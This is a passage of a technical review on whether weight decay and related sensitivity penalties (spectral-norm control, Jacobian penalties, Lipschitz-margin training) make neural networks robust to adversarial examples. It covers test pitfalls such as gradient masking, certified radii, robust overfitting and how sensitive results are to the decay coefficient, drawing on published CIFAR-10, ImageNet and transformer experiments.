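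In their graph experiments, accuracy under attack rose at first and then fell as training went on, while clean accuracy levelled off. But *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) reports that image networks became more robust late in training. A ReLU network is linear within small regions of its input space, and the density of these regions near the data fell as robustness improved. In a two-layer network trained on MNIST digits, the density fell earlier with stronger weight decay. Both patterns may be real, since the tasks and attacks differ, but robustness clearly can't be predicted from training length alone.

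### How a test can mislead

Many published defences only made the gradients hard for an attacker to use, and large weights can have the same effect. Suppose a network's score for the correct class is 110 higher than its score for every other class. The other classes have probabilities of about 10^−48, which the float32 number format rounds to zero. The computed gradient of the loss is also zero, so FGSM and PGD can't determine how to change the input, and the network looks perfectly robust. Dividing its scores by 100 changes no prediction and makes the attacks work again. A comparison of networks with and without a penalty can therefore favour the one without because its scores are larger.

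A one-step attack can also fail because the gradient changes as the input moves. According to Galloway and colleagues, Tramèr and colleagues found that ImageNet networks adversarially trained with a one-step attack often learned a loss surface with this property, so the attack produced weak, easily classified examples.

*Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) tested classifiers that represent each picture by the weights of a small network instead of by its pixels. The classifiers withstood attacks unusually well, especially when the perturbations were small, and the paper attributes this mainly to gradients that the attacks could not use. But AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, severely reduced their accuracy at the largest perturbation size tested.

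A sound test therefore assumes an attacker who knows the network and its defence, and uses many steps from several random starting points. It should also include an attack that needs no gradients, such as Square Attack, which tries random square patches and keeps those that help the attack. If this attack succeeds where PGD fails, the gradients were misleading. Athalye and colleagues recommend increasing ε until accuracy reaches zero. An ε of 128/255 is enough to turn every picture grey, so if accuracy is still above chance at that point, the attack isn't working properly. The test should also cover more than one norm.

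### Early doubts and a test on CIFAR-10

Researchers set weight penalties aside early as a defence against adversarial examples. Galloway et al. write that Szegedy et al. and Goodfellow et al. tested or mentioned them only briefly, and that most researchers did not regard adversarial examples as an overfitting problem. Goodfellow et al. reported one attempt, which used an L1 penalty of λ = 0.0025 on the first layer of a network of unstated depth and ended with 5% error on the training set. Later studies mostly cited this early judgement or ruled out any defence that seriously reduced clean accuracy, as a strong penalty usually does.

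Galloway and colleagues thought this evidence was too thin, so they ran a larger test on CIFAR-10. They trained a small four-layer convolutional network with 184,800 weights, with and without an L2 penalty of λ = 0.001. The network had no biases or normalisation layers, so the penalty acted directly on the size of its scores. They compared it with a 32-layer WideResNet that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. The small network had 0.4% as many weights as the WideResNet.

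Under a 20-step PGD attack with ε below 16/255, the penalty usually raised the small network's accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points. The largest gain was 6.8 points, at ε = 5/255. Above 16/255, the small network did better without the penalty, though accuracy had fallen to about 15% by then. The WideResNet was more accurate than both small networks until ε passed about 40/255, five times the perturbation size it was trained for.

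The order changed when the attack did. In another test, Galloway and colleagues swapped randomly chosen pixel values within each picture, treating the three colours separately. With 26% of the values swapped, accuracy was:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Small network with L2 penalty | 63.1% |
| WideResNet, adversarially trained | 31.7% |
| WideResNet, ordinary training | 15.4% |

The small network overtook the adversarially trained one once about 11% of the values were swapped. At 26%, people can easily see the noise but still recognise the pictures. A damaged camera might produce such random swaps, and nobody chose them to fool the network, so the result is more about robustness to corruption than to attack.

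The two networks differed much less under a deliberate attack on a few pixels. The attacker could raise as many as 1% of a picture's values to the maximum and tried to make the network choose a particular wrong class. With ten source pictures, the attack succeeded in 33% of attempts on the adversarially trained WideResNet and 20% on the small network. With 100 pictures, the rates were 28.4% and 26.9%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

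Galloway and colleagues also started from random noise and changed it to make the networks assign it to a chosen class. The small network with the penalty had confidence scores for the resulting images that were less than half those of the adversarially trained WideResNet. Low confidence is useful when a system receives inputs unlike its training data, but the scores depend on the overall size of the weights, which the penalty reduces by design.

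Most of these comparisons change the architecture as well as the penalty. The WideResNet is eight times as deep, has about 250 times as many weights, and uses normalisation. Only the comparison between the two small networks isolates the penalty, which improved accuracy under PGD by a few points. Galloway and colleagues found that the penalty itself also helped against pixel swaps, most clearly when fewer than 20% or between 40% and 90% of the values were swapped. They also noticed that networks that fitted the clean data less well lost accuracy more gradually under PGD, so some of the apparent robustness may come from underfitting.

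Even the isolated comparison may not show the effect of the penalty alone. The training procedure described for the small networks includes PGD examples from the 51st epoch onwards, and the paper attributes the rough-textured filters of the network without the penalty to PGD training. If both small networks were trained this way, the 3 to 6 points measure what the penalty added to adversarial training. The attacks also predate AutoAttack, so the accuracies from 2018 may be too high by today's standards.

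### Tests on newer networks

Few recent studies isolate the effect of weight decay on robustness. The most direct is *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025), which varied weight decay between 0.000001 and 0.01 in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It considered two kinds of attack by someone who can't see inside the network. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on substitute networks and hopes they also fool the target. In a query attack, the attacker adjusts a picture based on how the target's outputs change; the study used Square Attack with at most 500 queries. Both attacks had an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

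Stronger weight decay made the networks more vulnerable to transfer attacks. With very weak decay, accuracy under these attacks reached about 27% for ensembles whose members all trained on the full dataset and 65% for ensembles whose members each trained on a separate part of the data. But the split-data ensembles' clean accuracy fell to 77%. Against query attacks, weight decay made little difference to the full-dataset ensembles, whose accuracy stayed between 36% and 42%. Accuracy for the split-data ensembles ranged from 32% to 46% and tended to rise with stronger decay.

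Zimmer and Karame's explanation for this is that a smoother loss surface makes it harder for a query attack to find a small harmful perturbation. But smoothness also helps transfer attacks, because the substitute networks are usually smooth too, and adversarial examples transfer more easily between networks with similar gradients. Zimmer and Karame's substitutes used the standard settings, so a target with unusually weak decay differed from them more. An attacker who guessed this could also train substitutes with weak decay, which might remove some of the protection.

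Even when they tuned weight decay together with the learning rate, momentum and batch size, the results were well behind adversarial training. For a single network, accuracy was:

| Training | Clean | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the settings tried | 92% | 8% | 28% |
| Best settings found | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

Since the attackers had no access to gradients, the first two rows are probably too optimistic about a better-informed attacker.

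Newhouse and colleagues compared two fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, both with a clean accuracy of about 45%. The baseline used AdamW with ordinary weight decay and had a Lipschitz bound of 7,618.8. The other used Muon with a direct cap on the singular values of its weight matrices, and its bound was 15.2. Under ℓ2 attacks on 2,000 test images, the second network kept more of its accuracy as the perturbations grew. This supports the idea that lower sensitivity improves robustness, but it isn't evidence for weight decay, which left the bound about 500 times higher than the direct cap did. The two networks also used different optimisers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the optimiser or the constraint helped.

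The available tests on vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images, combine weight decay with adversarial training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) found no gain from raising or lowering weight decay from 0.05, for a vision transformer or for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) recommends a much higher value, 0.5. A small transformer trained with this recipe reached 37.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 35.5% for an earlier training method, but the recipe also used simpler changes to the training images. Neither result shows what weight decay does for a transformer without adversarial training. There seems to be no comparable test on language models, although nearly all of them are trained with weight decay.

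### Do explanations become more stable?

A perturbation can change the explanation people receive for a network's answer without changing the answer. One common explanation is a map of the gradient of the winning class's score with respect to each pixel, which shows where a small change would affect the score most. Earlier work had shown that an attacker can change such a map almost at will while keeping all the scores nearly the same. This matters if, for example, a bank uses the map to show that a credit decision did not depend on a forbidden characteristic.

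In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant until a unit switches on or off, and then it jumps. Smaller weights make the jumps smaller. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) prove an upper limit on how far the explanation map can change. This limit falls as the norms of the weight matrices fall, but it has the same weakness as the Lipschitz bound, because halving every weight lowers it without changing which pixels look most important.

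Their experiment avoids this weakness. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with five values of λ, added random noise to the test pictures, and calculated the correlation between the explanation maps with and without the noise. Multiplying a map by a constant doesn't affect a correlation, so smaller weights can't raise it just by shrinking the gradients. The correlation rose with λ. Values between 0.00005 and 0.005 gave clearly more stable maps than no decay, at similar accuracy, but accuracy dropped sharply above 0.01.

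Dombrowski and colleagues got the best results by combining weight decay with smoother activation functions and a direct penalty on curvature. With noise equal to 2.5% of the brightness range, the combination raised the average correlation from 0.32 to 0.73, so weight decay accounts for only part of that increase. All these tests used random noise. An attacker who searches for the most damaging perturbation would probably change the maps more, but the tests did not measure how much more.

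### Can a network fit its data and stay smooth?

A network may also have too few weights to fit its data smoothly, even with a weight penalty. Under the law of robustness, fitting noisy data with a smooth function takes many more weights than merely fitting it. Bubeck and colleagues first formulated the law for two-layer networks. Bubeck and Sellke then proved a general version under a condition called isoperimetry, which means roughly that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on most inputs.

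The proof compares two numbers. Suppose there are n examples with d inputs each, scaled so that every example has a length of about 1. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, the chance that it happens to fit the noise in all the labels is about e^(−nd/L²), leaving out constants. A network with p weights can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², so

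L ≥ about √(nd/p).

For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million, so by this formula a smooth fit with L near 1 needs about 154 million weights. That is about 1,500 times the 103,000 that are enough to memorise the pictures. The true requirement is probably lower, because real pictures vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent directions.

The law applies only to networks whose training error is below the noise level in the labels. A penalty strong enough to stop a network from fitting the noise avoids the conflict but raises the training error. But if a small network has to fit every noisy label, no choice of λ will make it smooth. The law doesn't imply that large networks are robust, since extra weights make a smooth fit possible but don't guarantee that training will find it.

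Later work removed the isoperimetry condition, but the resulting bound is much weaker. It grows in proportion to n^(1/d), which for CIFAR-10 is about 1.004. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects this version to robust generalisation, which is whether a low loss under attack on the training data carries over to new data. Bubeck and Sellke had called that connection an open problem. The paper finds that the bound grows with n at the same rate for all smooth functions taken together. Among functions with a small training loss, it also depends on the size of the perturbations.

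Their simplest result implies that a network with small weights can look very robust on its training data and do much worse on new inputs. Suppose the label noise has a variance of 0.25, and a network with Lipschitz constant L = 2 fits every training label exactly. A perturbation of size 0.1 can move its output by at most 0.2, so its squared loss under attack on the training data is at most 0.04. On new data its expected loss is at least 0.25 even without an attack, because no network can predict the noise. Lowering L to 1 would reduce the bound on the training loss to 0.01, but the loss on new data would still be at least 0.25.

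## Do penalties on sensitivity protect better than penalties on weight size?

Penalising a network's sensitivity to its input can protect it better than an L2 penalty does, but the benefit depends heavily on how the penalty measures sensitivity. In the most direct comparison, controlling each layer's spectral norm protected against an attack no better than weight decay did. A method that compared the whole network's sensitivity with its margins did much better. A bound on the Lipschitz constant can also prove that a prediction is safe, though for large networks, getting a useful bound has meant losing a lot of accuracy.

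### Shrinking only the largest singular value

An L2 penalty adds up the squares of all of a matrix's singular values, but only the largest, the spectral norm, enters the product bound on the Lipschitz constant. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, penalise that one alone. Their objective is

loss(w) + (λ/2) Σ σ(W_ℓ)²

where σ(W_ℓ) is the spectral norm of layer ℓ's weight matrix and the sum runs over the layers.

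Computing the spectral norms exactly at each training step would be slow, so Yoshida and Miyato estimate them by power iteration. The method starts with a random vector v of length 1, computes WᵀWv, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats with that as the new v. Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value. The direction with the largest singular value soon dominates, and the length of Wv approaches the spectral norm. For example, if W multiplies one coordinate by 3 and the other by 0.5, and v starts with equal parts of both, the first estimate is 2.15 and one round improves it to 2.999. Because the weights change little between training steps, Yoshida and Miyato keep v from one step to the next and run only one round each time.

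The gradient of this penalty shrinks only the largest singular value. If the data loss contributes no gradient and ηλ is 0.01, a hundred steps reduce a singular value of 3 to 1.1 and leave one of 0.5 unchanged. An L2 penalty of the same strength would also reduce the 0.5 to 0.18. Yoshida and Miyato argue that L2 may therefore discard information about the input. In a network trained with their penalty, the singular values were nearly equal. Weight decay made them all smaller but left a few much larger than the rest.

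They compared clean accuracy on four combinations of network and dataset. With batches of 64 examples, each penalty gave higher accuracy on two of the four. With batches of 4,096, the spectral penalty gave higher accuracy on all four, by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points. They did not attack any of the networks, so the experiment does not show whether a flatter set of singular values makes a network more robust.

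Convolutional layers pose another problem because they apply the same small filter at every position in a picture. Yoshida and Miyato arrange the filter weights in a table and penalise the table's spectral norm rather than the norm of the whole layer. A 3 × 3 filter can use each input value in nine places, so the layer's norm can be up to three times the table's. Over ten layers, that could make the product bound too low by a factor of 59,000.

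### Hard limits on each layer

A penalty discourages large norms, but a norm can still grow if this lowers the training loss enough. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) caps the norms instead. After each training step, if a weight matrix's norm exceeds the cap, the method divides the whole matrix by the ratio of its norm to the cap. For convolutions, it estimates the correct norm by running power iteration through the layer itself. The method can also cap the norms that govern ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations. These are easier to compute, since for ℓ∞ the norm of a fully connected layer is the largest sum of absolute weights into any unit.

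Parseval networks go further and push all the singular values towards 1. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, follow each ordinary training step with

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW,

where β is a small number. This changes each singular value s to (1 + β)s − βs³, which lowers values somewhat above 1 and raises those below it. A Parseval network also replaces the sum in each residual connection with a weighted average, which can't enlarge a change.

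These methods treat the smaller singular values very differently. Starting from 3 and 0.5, and ignoring the data, they give the following values once the larger has come down to 1:

| Method | Larger value | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | 1 | 0.17 |
| Rescaling the matrix to a cap of 1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Spectral-norm penalty | 1 | 0.5 |
| Clipping singular values at 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Parseval update, run to the end | 1 | 1 |

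Rescaling shrinks the matrix in the same proportions as an L2 penalty, but it stops once the norm reaches the cap, and fitting the data can't raise the norm back above it.

In Gouk and colleagues' tests, capping a network's sensitivity added little clean accuracy on its own. On CIFAR-100, it raised the accuracy of a VGG19 network from 56.1% to 57.5%. The cap helped more when combined with batch normalisation, raising accuracy from 64.2% to 70.2%. They had to cap the normalisation layers' scaling too, because those layers can otherwise restore the sensitivity the cap removes.

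A tight cap can also prevent a network from learning simple patterns. Gouk and colleagues trained small networks on the curve sin(x) + 0.2 cos(19x), a slow wave with a fast ripple on top. With moderate caps, the networks learned the slow wave and ignored the ripple, which would be desirable if the ripple were noise. With a cap of 1 on every layer, they didn't learn even the slow wave, although its slope never exceeds 1. Gouk and colleagues suspect that training failed to find a solution.

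### Penalising the gradient itself

Both approaches so far act on one layer at a time, so they can't take account of how layers combine. Another approach is to penalise the network's measured response to small changes in each training example. Drucker and LeCun introduced this in 1992 as "double backpropagation". In the form used by Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, the objective is

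loss + λ||∇ₓ loss||²

where ∇ₓ loss is the gradient that FGSM follows. A small perturbation of ℓ2 length ε can raise the loss by about ε||∇ₓ loss||, so the penalty discourages the damage that a weak attack would do. Training has to differentiate this gradient again to update the weights, which takes a second backward pass through the network. Adversarial training with ten PGD steps needs about ten extra passes.

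Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the penalty on handwritten digits, house numbers and letters in different typefaces. Networks trained with it resisted FGSM examples generated from other networks, and at large ε they generally did better than networks trained on FGSM examples. But they seemed vulnerable when the attacker used the networks' own gradients. On house numbers, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best protection against such attacks.

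One weakness of this penalty is that a network can lower it by becoming more confident. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness*, show that for a ReLU network with two classes,

||∇ₓ loss|| = (1 − p)ν,

where p is the probability given to the correct class and ν is how fast the difference between the two scores can change with the input. Suppose the margin is 4 and ν is 4, so the decision boundary is at a distance of about 1. The squared gradient is 0.0052. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles both the margin and ν and leaves the boundary where it was, but the squared gradient falls to 0.000007. The penalty is now about 700 times smaller and the network is exactly as easy to fool.

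A Jacobian penalty avoids this by leaving the loss out. The Jacobian J is the table of rates at which each class's score changes with each input value. (The J in D'Angelo and colleagues' work contained rates of change with respect to the weights.) Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, add

(λ/2) · average of ||J(x)||²

to the loss, where ||J(x)||² is the sum of the squared entries for example x.

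In a linear model with scores Wx, the Jacobian is W for every input, so this penalty is ordinary L2 weight decay. With more layers, the two penalties differ. In the earlier pair of layers, with factors of 3 and 0.5 followed by 0.5 and 3, the squared weights add up to 18.5 and ||J||² is 2 × 1.5², or 4.5. If both layers multiply by 3 and 0.5 in the same order, the squared weights still add up to 18.5, but ||J||² is about 81. An L2 penalty is the same for both networks, and so is a spectral-norm penalty, since every layer has a spectral norm of 3. The Jacobian penalty is about 18 times larger for the second network.

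Calculating J exactly takes one backward pass per class, or a thousand for ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues instead choose a random combination of the scores and compute only its gradient. The squared length of that gradient, multiplied by the number of classes, equals ||J||² on average. One random combination per example worked almost as well as the exact calculation. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual for a small network on MNIST and about twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

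Their MNIST results include an L2 penalty for comparison:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Size of the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 98.9% | 32.9 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 |
| L2 penalty | 99.2% | 4.6 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 |

The L2 penalty already removed 86% of the sensitivity without reducing accuracy. But a smaller Jacobian may partly reflect smaller scores, and the table doesn't give the margins. Hoffman and colleagues also plotted random slices through the input space, where L2 smoothed the boundaries between classes but didn't reliably move them away from the examples, while the Jacobian penalty did. They report significantly better resistance to random and adversarial perturbations with the Jacobian penalty.

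Neither gradient penalty guarantees robustness, because both measure only how the network responds to tiny changes in the training examples. The gradient may be quite different a short distance away or at a new image.

### The certified radius

A bound on the Lipschitz constant holds everywhere, so one can use it to prove that a particular prediction is safe. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, derive the proof from the margin. If the Lipschitz constant is at most L, an ℓ2 perturbation of length ε moves the list of scores by a distance of at most Lε. Say it lowers the correct class's score by a and raises a rival's by b. Then a² + b² is at most (Lε)², and the margin falls by a + b. For a fixed a² + b², this sum is largest when a and b are equal, which makes it √2 · Lε. No perturbation shorter than

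margin/(√2 · L)

can therefore change the prediction. This distance is the certified radius. With a margin of 2, it is 1.41 if L is 1 and about 0.02 if L is 58, the bound for ten layers with a spectral norm of 1.5 each.

The formula assumes the worst possible pair of classes. Tsuzuku and colleagues can replace √2 · L with L′ times the length of the difference between the two classes' last-layer weight vectors, where L′ bounds the Lipschitz constant of everything before the last layer. For two classes with weights (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), this makes the certified radius three times as large.

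The proof needs an upper bound on L, but power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping it early could lead to certifying a prediction that isn't safe. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore add a correction for the remaining error. Running many random starts can bring the probability that the correction holds very close to 1. A full singular value decomposition is the slower alternative.

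They also train for the certificate directly. The user chooses a radius c, and training adds √2 · cL to the score of every wrong class before computing the loss. Suppose the correct class scores 5, the best rival scores 3, and c is 1. If L is 1, the rival's score rises to 4.41 and the example still counts as correct. If L is 2, it rises to 5.83, which is above 5, so training has to widen the margin or reduce L. Scaling all the scores up or down doesn't help, because the margin and L change together, so the earlier objection about halving the weights doesn't apply. If c is too large, though, the best solution is a network that gives the same answer to every input.

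On a small convolutional network, Lipschitz-margin training raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. The DeepFool attack needed a median perturbation of 0.97 to fool the same network after ordinary training, so the median guarantee covered changes large enough to fool the ordinary network on about half of its inputs. Lipschitz-margin training also tightened the product bound on L, from about 40 times the steepest slope that Tsuzuku and colleagues could find to 1.4 times.

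A guarantee for one norm can be weak for another. On these images, an ℓ2 radius of 1.02 guarantees safety only against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.036. Kolter and Wong, using a slower method designed for ℓ∞, had certified ℓ∞ changes of 0.1 for more than 94% of examples with the same architecture.

### A direct comparison under attack

Tsuzuku and colleagues also trained a 16-layer wide residual network on photographs of house numbers in four ways. They attacked it with Carlini and Wagner's method, which searches over many steps for a short perturbation that changes the answer. The accuracies were:

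| Training | No attack | ℓ2 size 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.3% | 72.4% | 21.0% | 2.0% |
| Parseval network | 98.3% | 71.4% | 17.9% | 0.9% |
| Spectral-norm penalty | 98.3% | 73.7% | 20.4% | 1.4% |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.4% | 86.9% | 55.1% | 17.7% |

Weight decay did about as well as the two methods that control spectral norms, and slightly better against the larger perturbations. Cisse and colleagues had reported that Parseval networks were more robust than ordinary ones, but here they had no advantage. Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation cancelling the controls on the weights, whereas their own method includes the normalisation layers when it calculates L. Their method also enlarges the margins, unlike the others, so the table doesn't show how much each of these two differences helped. The table also has no network trained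 without a penalty, so it doesn't show how much weight decay helped.

The attack ran for 100 steps from a single starting point, which is weak by current standards, so all the accuracies under attack may be too high. The certified radii don't depend on the strength of an attack, but they were much smaller. Lipschitz-margin training gave a median certified radius of 0.029, enough to cover a change of one brightness level in about 55 of a picture's 3,072 values. With a modified architecture and a larger c, the median rose above 0.08, but clean accuracy fell to 86%. These radii are not a guide to the best that networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can do today, because research on certificates has continued since 2018. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2026) reviews that research.

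Computing time is rarely a good reason to prefer an L2 penalty over these methods. Calculating L during training takes about as much computation as adding one example to each batch, and even the Jacobian penalty takes far less than adversarial training with many PGD steps. Better reasons to choose the L2 penalty are that it works with any architecture and usually doesn't reduce clean accuracy when λ is well chosen. But it gives no useful guarantee, and an engineer who needs one has to accept some loss of accuracy.

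### Lipschitz limits in transformers

Newhouse and colleagues compared seven ways of controlling weight matrices, including weight decay, rescaling, clipping and a Parseval-like update. They trained 1,600 small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and 800 small transformers on Shakespeare's plays, and recorded the lowest loss each method reached at each Lipschitz bound.

The optimiser mattered as much as the method. Weight decay and rescaling both reached a lower loss with a smaller sensitivity bound under Muon than under AdamW, probably because Muon limits the spectral norm of each step. With AdamW, the best method was to reset only the largest singular value after each step, though this doesn't guarantee a cap because other singular values may grow during the same step. With Muon on CIFAR-10, rescaling and two forms of clipping came within one percentage point of weight decay's accuracy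 and had smaller sensitivity bounds. The remaining methods came within four points.

These bounds use a root-mean-square norm, so they must be converted to the ℓ2 norm before they can be used in the formula for the certified radius. For a network with 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, this means multiplying them by √(10/3072), or 0.057. The two CIFAR-10 networks that Newhouse and colleagues attacked had bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8, which become about 0.87 and 435. A margin of 2 would give certified radii of 1.6 and 0.003. However, the network with the larger radius has a clean accuracy of only about 45%.

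On Shakespeare, a transformer with two million parameters and a bound below 2 reached a validation loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that may not have been well tuned. At 145 million parameters, on web text, the cost was much higher:

| Largest norm allowed per matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (ordinary transformer) | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.28 |
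| 1, by rescaling | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.05 |
| 8, by clipping | 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.57 |
| 16, by rescaling | 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.28 |

The model with a bound of 10 has a perplexity of about 156, against 27 for the ordinary transformer. Matching the ordinary model took four times as much text and a bound too large to certify anything. Even with the bound of 10^110, any certified radius would be far smaller than the computer's rounding errors. The limits did keep training stable without layer normalisation, while the same architecture diverged without the limits.

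A small Lipschitz bound might still not protect a language model from altered prompts. An attacker who replaces a word makes a large change to the input, because the whole list of numbers representing that word changes. Newhouse and colleagues cap the root-mean-square size of each list at 1, so one replacement can move the input by as much as 2. With a bound of 10, the model's scores could then move by as much as 20, so the bound would rule out very little.

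## What does weight decay add to adversarial training?

With early stopping, well-chosen weight decay can add several percentage points to an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy (100% minus its robust error), even when clean accuracy hardly changes. But the useful range of λ is narrow. Weight decay also doesn't replace early stopping, because a constant λ strong enough to prevent overfitting also tends to keep the network from fitting its training data.

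### Robust overfitting

Training an ordinary image network for as long as possible usually doesn't make it worse on test data. Rice and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks do get worse, an effect they call robust overfitting. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, with a weight decay coefficient of λ = 0.0005, and divided the learning rate by ten after 100 epochs and again after 150. Shortly after the first reduction, robust error on the test pictures was 43.2% under a ten-step PGD attack. It rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust error on the training pictures kept falling.

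Clean test error fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so an engineer who watched only clean error would have noticed nothing wrong. The same pattern appeared on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | Limit on the perturbation | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
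| House numbers | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet figures come from continuing to train a network that another group had released. They are noisier than the others, with a standard deviation of about nine points over the last five epochs.

Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent robust overfitting, and their lowest errors were higher. Doubling the network's width reduced the lowest error to 41.8% and the final error to 48.8%, but the network still overfitted.

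Early stopping was the simplest remedy. Using a smaller network, a pre-activation ResNet18, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and kept the version that did best on them. Its robust test error was 46.9%, almost as low as the 46.7% of the best version at any point in training.

Plain adversarial training, stopped at its best point, had a slightly lower robust error than the published result for TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and perturbed pictures. The errors were 42.3% and 43.4% under the same attack. Researchers had regarded the TRADES result as a large improvement over plain adversarial training. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%.

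### Can a stronger penalty replace early stopping?

Rice and colleagues then tried other remedies on the smaller network. They tested four strengths of L1 penalty and six of L2, from 0.0005 to 5, mostly a factor of ten apart. With the best setting for each method, the robust errors were:

| Method | Best point in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out pictures | 46.7% | 46.9% |
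| L1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| L2 penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Hiding part of each picture (cutout) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Blending pairs of pictures (mixup) | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Extra pictures labelled by another network | 40.2% | 47.1% |

For early stopping, the last column gives the error of the selected version of the network. Among the other methods, the two weight penalties had the highest final robust errors. Stronger penalties removed the gap between training and test performance, but only by making the network fit so badly that its final robust error was even higher.

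The L2 result of 55.2% is not comparable with the 51.4% in the first experiment, which used a larger network, a Wide ResNet. Rice and colleagues put the Wide ResNet's usual advantage at about 3.5 points. They say that explicit penalties help to some degree, but they don't report the smaller network's final error with the default λ, so readers can't calculate the improvement. The paper also gives the best λ as 0.005 in one place and 0.05 in another, and both values were tested. An appendix gives the final L2 error as 51.4%, but the 8.8-point increase listed beside it matches 55.2%.

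Early stopping has a drawback too, because the version it selected had a clean error of 18.2%, compared with 15.9% for the network trained to the end with an L1 penalty.

At the best point in training, tuning the L2 penalty improved robust error by only 0.3 points over the default. However, the default already included weight decay of 0.0005, and the search tried no smaller values, so this small gain doesn't show that weight decay hardly matters once training stops early.

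### How sensitive is robust accuracy to λ?

Weaker decay turned out to do a lot of harm. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, compared the settings behind 21 published defences on CIFAR-10 and found three different values of λ: 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005. They then trained two wide residual networks with each value, against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, and kept the version with the highest PGD accuracy from each run. These were the accuracies:

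| Network | λ | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0001 | 86.21% | 49.74% | 47.58% |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0002 | 86.73% | 51.39% | 49.03% |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | 86.97% | 57.57% | 53.26% |

For WRN-34-10, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.0005 added 7.2 points of accuracy under PGD and 5.8 under AutoAttack, while clean accuracy rose by only 0.2. Choosing λ by clean accuracy would have meant using 0.0002 for this network and losing 3.5 points under AutoAttack.

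These gains come on top of early stopping. Networks with weaker decay learned faster at first but began to overfit sooner. Pang and colleagues also tried lowering the learning rate before overfitting began, and λ = 0.0005 still gave the best robustness. Plots of the decision boundary around sample pictures showed wider margins with this value.

The choice of weight decay coefficient, λ, can affect accuracy under attack more than the choice of defence does. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with λ = 0.0005 instead of 0.0002, its AutoAttack accuracy rose by 2.0 to 3.8 points, depending on the network and the other settings. This put it ahead of the best comparable result on the AutoAttack leaderboard at the time.

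Improvements from new architectures can be just as small. In *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a network that mixes four kinds of building block and learns how much to use each. With λ = 0.0005, it reached 54.1% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 52.0% for a WRN-34-10 trained the same way. That 2.2-point gain is about half what Pang and colleagues got under PGD by changing λ from 0.0002 to 0.0005 in a WRN-34-10. Other settings matter too. Du and colleagues' WRN-34-10 had an AutoAttack accuracy of 50.0%, about two points below Pang and colleagues' network with the same λ, although Du and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only an eighth of the test images.

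The best λ also depends on the network and the training method. With several activation functions that can output negative values, λ = 0.0005 did much worse than 0.00005. In two faster forms of adversarial training, which ran for 15 and 24 epochs, raising λ from 0.0002 to 0.0005 improved AutoAttack accuracy by just 1.1 and 1.4 points.

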